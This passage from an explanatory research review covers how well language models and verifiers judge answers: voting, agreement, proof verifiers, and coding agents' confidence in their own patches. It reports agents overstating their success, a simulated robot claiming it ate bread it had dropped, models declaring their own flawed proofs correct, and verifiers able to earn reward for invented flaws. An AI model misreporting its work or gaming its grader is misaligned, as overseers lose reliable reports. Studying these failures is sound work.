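C rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. On 500 problems from MATH, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509 for the 8B model and from 0.297 to 0.487 for the 32B model. The 8B model also gave fewer distinct answers in total with reasoning, 339 instead of 522. On GPQA-Diamond, where both modes had the same four options, the 8B model's C still rose from 0.650 to 0.771.

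A reasoning model makes fewer mistakes, and the problems it still gets wrong may be unusual. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes had made at least two errors. C rose in all nine comparisons with enough problems. Several of the individual increases could be due to chance, so the evidence is mainly that all nine were in the same direction.

A simple calculation shows the effect on agreement. If each sample is right with probability p, two matching samples are right with probability

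p² / (p² + (1 − p)² · C)

When p is 0.6, raising C from 0.379 to 0.509 lowers this from 86% to 82%. In the experiment, turning reasoning on lowered the AUROC of agreement for the 8B model from 0.952 to 0.918 on the MATH problems, and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four benchmarks together. The 32B model showed the same pattern. This result is less uniform than the one for C, because agreement did better without reasoning on only three of the five individual benchmarks.

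Voting stayed nearly as useful overall, because reasoning also left fewer problems for voting to get wrong. Averaged over the benchmarks and both models, three or fewer of the eight samples were right on 37% of problems without reasoning and 14% with it. On the MATH problems, voting over eight samples gave four reasoning models and four others each about a quarter of the improvement still available to them.

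Weighting the votes by confidence did not help. Althoubi tried signals such as token probabilities, answer length and a hidden-state probe in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. None beat plain majority voting by more than chance would explain, and the weighted vote returned the same result 98.5% of the time. The gains Del and colleagues found from combining signals are compatible with this, because their combined score estimates whether the majority answer is right and doesn't replace it. That estimate is useful for deciding when to abstain, even if the score would never change which answer wins.

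### When should a check overturn a vote?

In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) worked out how good a check has to be before a system should let it overrule the majority. They sampled four solutions per problem from small open models, using Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-NeMo-12B and Gemma 3 4B on GSM8K and only the last two on harder problems. About half of the problems were originals, and the rest were versions with one condition changed.

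On a development portion of GSM8K, an answer with one of the four votes was right 9.7% of the time, and an answer with three votes was right 77.8% of the time. The odds of being right, p/(1 − p), are 0.107 for the first and 3.50 for the second. A check multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio:

Λ = P(check accepts | answer is right) / P(check accepts | answer is wrong)

An accepted answer with one vote therefore overtakes a rival with three votes only if

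Λ > 3.50 / 0.107 ≈ 32

A weaker majority takes a smaller Λ to overturn. An answer with two votes was right 51.1% of the time, so an answer with one vote needs a Λ of about 10 to beat it. Any Λ above 1 is enough to break a two-two tie.

When the small models checked their own GSM8K solutions, they accepted 57.0% of the right answers and 36.5% of the wrong ones. Their Λ was 1.6, which raises the chance that a one-vote answer is right from 9.7% to about 15%, far too low to overturn three votes. The open model GPT-OSS-120B accepted 86.7% of the right answers and 1.8% of the wrong ones. Its Λ of 47.5 raises the same chance to about 84%.

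The calculation leaves out the self-check's verdict on the majority answer, which could count as further evidence. If that verdict were independent of the verdict on the challenger, including it would raise the self-check to only 2.3. The true value is lower because both verdicts come from one reading of the problem and so are not independent.

The bar is an estimate. When Agrawal and colleagues recalculated it from all their GSM8K samples, it came to 51.9 for a three-to-one split, slightly above the stronger checker's 47.5. That checker overturned 14 such majorities anyway, correcting ten wrong answers and making two right ones wrong. Most of its 66 changes on GSM8K were on closer votes, where the bar was 6.3 or lower, so the overall gain hardly depends on the exact bar for three-to-one splits.

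The table shows the accuracy of the answers the system returned. JEEBench contains problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of four samples | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Structured check by the same model | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| Structured check by GPT-OSS-120B | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| Free-form check by GPT-OSS-120B | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
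| Right answer among the four samples | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

Self-checking lowered accuracy on all three sets, though the loss on JEEBench could be due to chance. Both checkers used the same prompt, candidates and decision rule, so the change from a loss to a gain came from the choice of checker alone. One self-check involved a problem in which a girl is paid for mowing the lawn only after her first four times. The model quoted that condition word for word, then approved a solution that included payment for every mowing. It had misread the condition, probably much as it had when solving the problem.

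The structured check was the researchers' own method. For each candidate, the checker had to quote the facts the solution relied on, state whether the solution used them correctly, and test each condition its strategy required. If no candidate passed, the system kept the majority answer. In the free-form check, GPT-OSS-120B saw the same candidates, reasoned without a required structure, and chose the one it judged correct or none.

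The free-form check did better on every set because the structured one became too strict on harder problems. The structured check passed 86.7% of right answers on GSM8K, but only 60.8% on MATH-500 and 25.0% on JEEBench. Agrawal and colleagues could not establish why. Solution length did not explain the drop, even though longer solutions give a strict check more to reject. Strictness has some value when overturning a right answer would do serious harm. On MATH-500, the structured check overturned one correct majority answer and the free-form check overturned five.

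### What the comparison leaves open

The most important missing control is GPT-OSS-120B answering the problems by itself. It is much stronger than the generators and might solve most of the problems. If it did better alone than any of these systems, there would be little practical reason to sample answers from the small models and then check them.

The experiment also doesn't compare the check with four more samples from the generator. Agrawal and colleagues think extra samples would help less, which is a reasonable extrapolation because going from three samples to four added only 0.6, 1.4 and 0.9 percentage points on the three sets.

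The result also does not show whether the checker's strength or its independence matters more, because GPT-OSS-120B differs from the generators in family, size and reasoning training. Earlier evidence that models have little or no special advantage in judging their own finished answers suggests that strength matters more. Testing checkers of several sizes from one family would help settle the question.

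The altered problems may also be biased, because GPT-OSS-120B helped to approve them and a problem entered the set only if the model solved it correctly. The original problems had no such filter, and the free-form check still beat majority voting on them by 4.5, 9.8 and 13.2 points, so the filter doesn't explain the gain.

### What each method costs

The figures below are settings researchers used in their experiments, and most of the methods would also work with fewer samples or examples. The text column counts only what a model writes to produce the score, not the answers.

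| Method | Answers sampled | Checking passes | Text written for the score | Graded examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | none | a number | none |
| Agreement | 4 to 10 | none | none | none |
| Semantic entropy | 5 to 10 | none, but a small model groups the answers | none | none |
| Stated confidence with agreement | 2 | none | a number per sample | none |
| P(True) | 1 | 1 | none | none, or 20 in the prompt |
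| Hidden-state probe | 1 | none | none | up to 1,000 problems |
| Finetuned correctness classifier | 1 | 1 | none | 1,000 to 20,000 answers |
| Score-only verifier with best-of-N | 100 | 100 | none | about 750,000 solutions |
| Generative verifier with best-of-N | up to 256 | up to 32 per solution | up to 2,048 tokens per check | graded solutions, with written analyses |
| Free-form check by a stronger model | 4 | 1 if the samples disagree | one analysis of all the candidates | none |

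A model needs much less computing time to read a text than to write one, because it can process the tokens of an existing text in parallel but has to produce new ones one at a time. Checking an answer with P(True) therefore adds little computing time, while each extra sample takes as much as the first. Reasoning makes this difference larger. In the tests by Althoubi, the Qwen3 models wrote about 6,300 tokens per answer with reasoning on and 1,400 with it off. Four extra samples would take about 25,000 tokens with reasoning, compared with 5,600 without.

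The examples used to train a classifier or probe are graded once, so the grading work per answer falls as a system uses it more. But the classifier or probe may need new examples when the subject or the generator changes, since calibration often transfers poorly. Counting how often samples agree requires no training, so it avoids this repeated work.

### More solutions or more checks?

Researchers often compare a verifier with majority voting at the same number of solutions, which leaves out the cost of the checks. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, instead gave the two methods the same amount of computation. The verifier was generative and usually shared its underlying model with the generator. With S solutions and V written checks of each, the cost is

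C = S · (1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution, and the unit is the cost of one solution. Their finetuned verifiers could write checks twice as long as the solutions, so λ was 2. Eight solutions with 32 checks each then cost 8 × 65, as much as 520 solutions with no checks.

For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH problems, voting did better than verification with the same amount of computation, until that amount became large. Verification looked more efficient in the usual comparison, which counts solutions, because it matched voting with a quarter as many. The table shows how much more computation verification needed than voting to reach voting's best result.

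| Generator and test | To match voting's best result | For the reported gain | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | 256 times | nearly double |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |

For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions. Verification did better than voting only beyond eight times that budget, which is roughly the compute needed to generate 1,000 solutions per problem. Few applications would use that much on one question. QwQ-32B, the one reasoning model in the study, needed a smaller multiple, but each of its solutions is far longer.

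Verification was most useful on hard problems, where right answers are often in the minority and adding more votes doesn't help. On the hardest level of MATH, it improved on voting by up to 30% in relative terms. A finetuned verifier matched one that only followed a prompt while using as little as a sixteenth of the computation, so better verifiers would reduce the computation needed for checking to beat voting.

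Singhi and colleagues also estimated how best to divide a compute budget, C, between generating solutions and checking them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the compute, the best split should therefore have about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

These results apply to verifiers that write a long analysis of every solution, often many times. A verifier that outputs only a score avoids most of that computation. The tests were also small, with 128 MATH problems and 30 from each year of AIME, so a gain of 2.5% on AIME is less than one problem.

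### Checking only when samples disagree

Agrawal and colleagues got better results with much less compute, partly because their checker read all the candidates in one pass and they skipped the check when all four samples agreed. If every sample gives the same answer, a check can't select a different one. Skipping these cases avoided 74% of checks on GSM8K, 38% on MATH-500 and 10% on JEEBench. On GSM8K, the structured check added 44% to the tokens used, compared with 168% if it had run every time.

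The free-form check used even fewer tokens. Counting both what the checker read and what it wrote, it added 21% to the tokens on GSM8K, 49% on MATH-500 and 69% on JEEBench. One more sample would have added about 25%, so the check used fewer tokens than one extra sample on GSM8K, the easiest set, and nearly as many as three on JEEBench, the hardest. These figures count a checker token the same as a generator token. That is fairer than the model names imply, because GPT-OSS-120B uses only about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, while the generators have 4 to 12 billion. The check also increased users' wait from about 6.5 to 10 seconds on GSM8K and from 31 to 73 seconds on JEEBench.

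With stronger generators, checking may have almost nothing left to correct. Three models of 24B to 72B parameters reached 96.9% on the same GSM8K problems by majority vote, and picking a correct sample whenever there was one would have raised that only to 99.0%. Their samples disagreed on 88 of 1,170 answers, and one of the 1,082 unanimous answers was wrong.

Unanimity is much weaker evidence on hard problems. On JEEBench, 46% of the small models' unanimous answers were wrong. If a system has to return one of its samples, checking unanimous answers can't change the result. But a system that can abstain would return those wrong answers if it relied on agreement alone, so it needs to check unanimous answers too, at least on questions this hard. Reasoning models could need this check more than their accuracy suggests, because their wrong answers agree more often.

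## Can agents tell whether their finished work is correct?

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. It may produce a change to a large program, which has no short answer to match or vote on. In tests from 2026, agents greatly overestimated their chances of success. When they reviewed finished code without running it, their estimates were little better than chance at separating good work from bad. Agents seem to judge better when they can observe what the work achieved. They can't run a written mathematical proof or observe its effects, so developers have trained verifiers to grade proofs, and further verifiers to check the grading.

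### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extended P(IK) from single questions to whole tasks. They ran coding agents on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. A patch (the agent's set of changes) counted as correct if it passed the task's tests.

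A second agent, running on the same model, estimated the probability of success. It could read and search the code but couldn't run it, which kept it from seeing the test results. It made its estimates at three stages:

- **Before:** it read the task description and the existing code.
- **During:** it read the record of the work so far, after 25%, 50% and 75% of the coding agent's steps.
- **After:** it read the finished patch and the changed code.

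The table also includes a second kind of review after the work, in which the agent was prompted to look for bugs. Some of the average estimates are calculated from the paper's overconfidence figures.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate, before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate, after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
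| Average estimate, after a bug search | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC, before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, after a bug search | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| ECE, before | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| ECE, after | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE, after a bug search | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

The ordinary reviews after the work overestimated the chance of success by 34 to 55 percentage points. An agent that answered 50% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.25, and all nine combinations in the table did worse. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed patches were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of those for successful patches were below 0.3.

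Reading the patch did not clearly help. For GPT, the 95% interval for AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, the intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. AUROC fell slightly in all three models, but the intervals are so wide that this could be chance. The lack of a visible gain is still surprising, because on mathematics problems another Claude model's confidence had gone from uninformative to useful once it had solved the problem.

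Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success, because the coder would need the exact name of a setting in the underlying browser engine and had no documentation to consult. The agent raised its estimate to 82% after reading a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

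During the work, confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. A system that stopped work when confidence dropped would therefore have abandoned successful runs as well as failing ones. Gemini was a partial exception, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% at the first checkpoint to 17% at the last, which was below its real success rate, yet the review of the finished patch gave an average estimate of 61%.

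### Looking for bugs

Under the bug-finding prompt, the reviewer had to look for problems, such as unusual inputs the patch would mishandle, and report them before giving an estimate. One patch was meant to make a missing identifier appear in the search results of OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. It added the identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct, noting that the code handled similar identifiers in the same way. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further and saw that the function that builds the response would still leave the identifier out. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

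These reviews lowered ECE for all three models, but cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23. The lower ECE may not mean that the reviews found more real bugs, because when most patches fail, an agent can improve its calibration just by lowering all its estimates. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how much the prompt lowered the estimates for successful and failed patches.

For GPT, the estimates fell by 11 percentage points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones, so the bug search did not noticeably help distinguish them. Platt scaling (temperature scaling with a second fitted constant added to the log-odds) brought the ECE of GPT's ordinary reviews down to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. The rescaled scores are still not a useful check on individual patches, because with an AUROC of 0.58 they would probably all lie fairly close to 35%.

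For the other two models, the estimates fell more on failed patches than on successful ones. Gemini's fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. This would be expected if the search had found real bugs, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and p = 0.09 for Claude).

In a small test with 25 patches per comparison, GPT and Gemini were overconfident about each other's patches as well as their own, so favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence either. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of being correct and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence was too high with all three methods it tested, though still usable for ranking. It suggests that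 an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it.

### How much of the gap comes from bad tests?

Some of the patches that failed may have been good. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes these tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24% and notes that some tests require the exact class names used in the original solution.

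A test like that rejects working code and makes a reviewer who approved it look overconfident. But even if 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and the tests wrongly failed a correct patch on every one of them, the true success rates would be 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude, still below the average estimates of 73%, 77% and 61%. Bad tests therefore can't account for all of the overconfidence, although under this extreme assumption they would account for most of Claude's. Wrong grades also tend to pull AUROC towards 0.5, so the agents may be somewhat better at telling good patches from bad than the table shows.

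### Running the agent again

Repeating a task is one way to look for mistakes without judging the patch. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) ran four agents five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, but only 44% passed, and on 19 tasks all five patches failed. For almost every task and model, either all five runs succeeded or none did, so a second attempt would seldom have revealed a mistake in the first.

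Mehta also argues that the agents kept producing the same wrong fix. GPT-5's failed patches for the same task scored 0.85 on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.53 for patches from different tasks. This comparison probably overstates how much the agents repeated their mistakes, because patches for the same task tend to change the same part of the program whether they are right or wrong.

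Prompts meant to prevent misreadings barely helped. Telling the agents to explain the bug before editing raised GPT-5's success rate from 44.4% to 46.0% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 65.2% to 64.8%. When told to write a failing test first, GPT-5 succeeded 44.0% of the time.

In another experiment, Mehta fixed the bug in advance and gave the agents the original bug report, so the right response was to change nothing. All four models usually failed to recognise that the code was already correct, editing it in 60% to 90% of runs.

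### Robots that can see the result

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that control a simulated body in furnished rooms. Eight models, including GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each attempted 100 tasks, such as finding and eating bread and then lying down. In about half the runs, the simulator secretly interfered, for example by making the agent drop what it was holding.

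Before starting, each agent predicted which of the task's requirements it would meet. Afterwards, it listed those it thought it had met, using a final camera image, a written record of the visible objects and its own history. Each time, it also gave the probability that its list was exactly right.

The lists made afterwards were more accurate than the forecasts for all eight models, and their ECE was lower. ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.09 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 0.55 to 0.35 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The agents still generally overestimated how much they had completed, and their confidence was still too high. Using a fitted curve to recalibrate their confidence after the work reduced ECE to between 0.09 and 0.14 on tasks left out of the fitting.

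AUROC after the work ranged from 0.69 to 0.86, much higher than for the coding agents, but the two sets of figures measure different things. Here, a robot that correctly reports its own failure counts as right. The tasks also range from simple gestures to long chores, so an agent can raise its AUROC just by being less confident about the chores. AUROC was higher after the work than for the forecasts in five models and lower in three.

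The improvement in accuracy probably comes from seeing the outcome, which the code reviewers could not do. But an agent can misread what it sees. After the simulator made one agent drop its bread, the agent concluded from its empty hand that it had eaten, and reported progress with 88% confidence. The bread was visible on the floor, and the agent's hunger reading had not changed.

### Correcting code with and without tests

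A coding agent can check its work by running tests. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of deciding when a model should rewrite a program. In one, a hidden-state probe estimated the model's uncertainty, and the model tried again while the estimate was above a threshold. In the other, the model tried again until the program passed the tests. Both methods allowed at most five attempts.

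| Model and test set | First program | Rewriting guided by the probe | Rewriting guided by tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HumanEval | 39% | 29% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, HumanEval | 81% | 77% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, HumanEval | 61% | 58% | 87% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, BigCodeBench | 27% | 24% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, BigCodeBench | 30% | 26% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, BigCodeBench | 18% | 24% | 38% |

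The probe made results worse in five of six cases, because it often led the model to replace a correct program with a wrong one. The losses were small in absolute terms. The HumanEval comparison had only 31 problems, and two of its three losses were one problem each.

The gains from testing are less impressive than they look, because the tests that stopped the rewriting appear to be the same ones that graded the final program. A method with access to the grading tests can hardly do worse than the first attempt. The last column mostly shows how often these small models can write a passing program within five tries. (Tests that miss a bug raise a separate problem.)

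The paper also uses the term "P(True)" misleadingly, to mean the share of a model's sampled programs that pass the tests rather than the model's own judgement of an answer. This pass rate correlated with correctness at up to 0.84, far higher than the other measures. But the tests determine both quantities, so the correlation is not evidence that a model can judge its own code.

### How a verifier grades a proof

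A proof in ordinary language has no tests to run, and often no final answer to compare with a known one. *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a system that DeepSeek released in November 2025, uses a verifier that reads the proof and writes out the problems it finds. The verifier then grades the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic is sound but it has minor errors or missing details, and 0 if it has a fatal error or a serious gap.

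Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. They trained the verifier by reinforcement learning. If its grade is s′ and the expert's is s, the reward is

reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

This reward does not encourage the verifier to express doubt. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of deserving a 1 and a 40% chance of deserving a 0. A grade of 1 earns 0.6 on average, 0.5 earns 0.5, and 0 earns 0.4. The verifier does best by giving a 1, although the Brier score would favour a grade of 0.6. A single grade is therefore not a probability. The system gets finer scores by averaging the grades from many separate analyses.

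### Checking the grader

Another weakness of the reward is that a verifier earns it in full for correctly giving a flawed proof a 0, even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to read the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis. It judges whether the reported flaws are real and whether they justify the grade. Its training data were analyses that experts had rated in the same way. The team multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct grade with an invented reason earned little or nothing.

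The average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier assigned those quality scores, and the verifier had been trained to score well on them, so the improvement may be overstated.

DeepSeek later used the two checks to label new proofs without people:

1. The verifier analyses the proof several times.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier checks several times whether the flaw is real, and the majority decides.
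3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest grade survive, the proof gets that grade.
4. If no reported flaw survives, the proof gets a 1. In unclear cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

The method works because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. It replaced human graders entirely in the last two rounds of training. The team reports that the method's labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but gives no error rate.

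In the same paper, when a model had to write a proof and evaluate it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The team therefore changed the reward so that the proof's grade counts for 76% and the self-assessment for 24%. A model that writes a worthless proof gets a reward of 0.24 if it describes the faults accurately and zero if it claims the proof is perfect.

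For the hardest problems, the final system kept a pool of 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results and found that the system had fully solved 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, 4 of 6 from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The proofs of all 20 solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model could usually identify the real errors. These results are encouraging, but 24 contest problems are too few to show how often a flawed proof would pass.

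### Published error rates

More direct measurements came in 2026. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to six problems from the 2025 US olympiad, producing 48 proofs that experts graded from 0 to 7. They measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa:

QWK = 1 − (Σ w · O) / (Σ w · E)

O is how often each pair of grades occurred, E is how often it would occur by chance, and w is the squared difference between the two grades divided by 49. A three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point one. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

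Agreement between two experts was 0.76. No model scored above 0.53 when given only the problem and the proof, and none reached 0.70 when also given a correct solution and a marking scheme. Even with that help, when each model's final grade was the most common of 16, Gemini 3 Pro was too generous by 1.4 points on average and Qwen3.5-27B by 1.8, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was too strict by 0.6. The errors in the proofs were deliberately subtle, so the models might do better on ordinary mistakes.

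Having a model argue for each of the eight possible grades and then judge the arguments over several rounds raised Gemini's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63 and reduced its overgrading to 0.3 points. But this method needs a correct solution for comparison, which nobody has for an open problem.

Other checks also found verifiers too lenient. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a verifier and GPT-5.4 disagreed about 17 solutions. On inspection, the verifier was wrong about 13 of them, having accepted ten that left out an important step and rejected three sound ones. These were only the disputed cases, so they don't give an overall error rate. In *ProofVerifier* (2026), people rechecked small samples of machine-made grades, and agreement ranged from 50% to 87% depending on the contest and the model that wrote the proofs.

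Scoring a verifier on where it reports errors can miss imaginary flaws, which DeepSeek's meta-verifier was built to catch. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests verifiers on research papers with known errors and uses GPT-5.4 mini to check whether each reported error matches a known one. A report counts as right if it names the right place, such as the right theorem, so a verifier could get credit for an imaginary flaw in a theorem that has a real one.

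A verifier's approval is weaker evidence for proofs of open problems, because few of the proposed proofs are right. Suppose 2% of proofs are right, and a verifier accepts all the right ones and rejects 90% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, it would accept 20 right ones and 98 wrong ones, so only 17% of the accepted proofs would be right.

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Gemini to attempt 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI verifier narrowed down the candidate solutions, and human experts judged those that remained. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), 6.5% of the 200 candidates graded right or wrong were "meaningfully correct". This may be a stricter standard than validity, since a valid proof can answer a trivial misreading of the question.

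Results were better on problems closer to everyday research. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas (intermediate results) from their current work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that experts judged about five of OpenAI's solutions correct. A majority of assessors accepted six solutions from Aletheia, a DeepMind agent that checks and revises its own proofs.

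A formal proof avoids the need for such judgements. In a language such as Lean, a program checks every step, and a proof that passes is correct. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October 2026, 42% of them with complete Lean proofs. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, together about 5% of the total.

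Lean can't yet replace expert readers everywhere, because some research uses concepts that its mathematical library doesn't define. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test in which people graded research-level proofs, written in ordinary language, entirely by hand. Thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three reading each one.

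## How far can an imperfect check be trusted?

If a verifier passes only one wrong proof in ten, most of the proofs it approves can still be wrong if correct ones are rare enough. The same is true of any checker that accepts or rejects answers, and sampling more answers doesn't solve the problem. Other limits come from how people measure and use the scores. Automated graders make mistakes, scores change when someone rewords a prompt, and a statistical guarantee can require more graded answers than a project has.

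### The share of accepted answers that are right

Let p be the generator's accuracy on a question, t the rate at which right answers pass the check, and f the rate at which wrong answers pass. Of all the sampled answers, a share pt are right and pass, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and pass. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

A checker with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 30% of the time, 27% of its answers are right and accepted, and 7% are wrong and accepted, so 79% of the accepted answers are right. If the generator is right only 5% of the time, 4.5% of its answers are right and accepted, and 9.5% are wrong and accepted, so 32% of the accepted answers are right.

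Many real checkers are worse than this one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collected error rates from 58 studies, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges. The last two columns show the formula's results for some of these rates.

| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right, p = 0.3 | p = 0.05 |
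|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 10% | 79% | 32% |
| A language model as verifier, MATH-500 | 83.8% | 33.6% | 52% | 12% |
| One of eight judges at random, MATH-500 | 93.1% | 50.7% | 44% | 9% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained verifier | 60.8% | 2.0% | 93% | 62% |

AceMath-7B-RM does best here, but researchers measured its rates on artificially corrupted solutions, which may be easier to reject than a generator's own mistakes. It also rejects almost two in five right answers, which is a serious problem mainly when the system can't sample again. In Iyengar's data on software agents, using a verifier to filter a single patch per issue lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct patches and there were no others to replace them.

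The table holds t and f constant as questions get harder, which is probably too optimistic. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both generators and verifiers on 12 benchmarks. Verifiers recognised right answers less often on harder problems, but how often they rejected wrong answers showed no clear trend. One verifier that Gupta and Joshi cite rejected 49% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Both p and t therefore tend to be lower on hard questions.

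### Why trying again doesn't help

Suppose a system keeps sampling answers to one question until something passes. Each sample is a new draw, so the failures before it have no effect on it. An answer that passes on the fiftieth attempt is as likely to be right as one that passes on the first. If s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that a sample passes, then Iyengar's formula for the chance of returning a right answer within N samples is

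(pt / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, and the second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer. More samples raise only the second. In the example with p = 0.05, the system returns a right answer 4.5% of the time with one sample, 25% with ten and 32% with fifty. More samples can't raise it above 32%, even though there is a 92% chance that at least one of the fifty is right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same limit for a checker that accepts every right answer.

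Across many questions, answers accepted on later attempts are less likely to be right than those accepted early. Suppose the generator is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 5% of the time on the rest, with the same checker. Among answers that pass on the first attempt, 87% are right. By the tenth attempt, almost all the easy questions already have an accepted answer, so the answers that pass then come from hard questions, and 32% of them are right.

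If a system instead returns the highest-scoring answer, its accuracy is limited by how often answers at the very top of the score range are right. That limit can be higher or lower than the average accuracy of accepted answers. If wrong answers dominate the top, accuracy falls as more answers are sampled, as it did for Cobbe and colleagues' verifier beyond 400 samples.

Checking each answer several times helps only if it raises the acceptance rate for right answers by a larger factor than the rate for wrong ones. Iyengar compared one verdict from a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such verdicts. On MATH-500, taking the majority raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers, but by a larger factor, from 50.7% to 53.4%, for wrong ones. For a third of the wrong answers, at least six of the eight judges had accepted the answer, so more votes mostly confirmed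 the mistake. On GPQA's science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and the share of questions answered correctly rose by 4.8 percentage points with 64 samples per question.

The formula also gives the number of accepted answers experts must read for each right one. This is 1 divided by the share of accepted answers that are right, or about three when that share is 32%. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tried to reduce this number while losing no more than 5% of the right solutions. Extra votes from GPT-OSS-120B soon stopped helping. It worked better to have the model propose specific errors, in the whole solution and in its parts, and then judge separately whether each one was real and serious enough to invalidate the solution.

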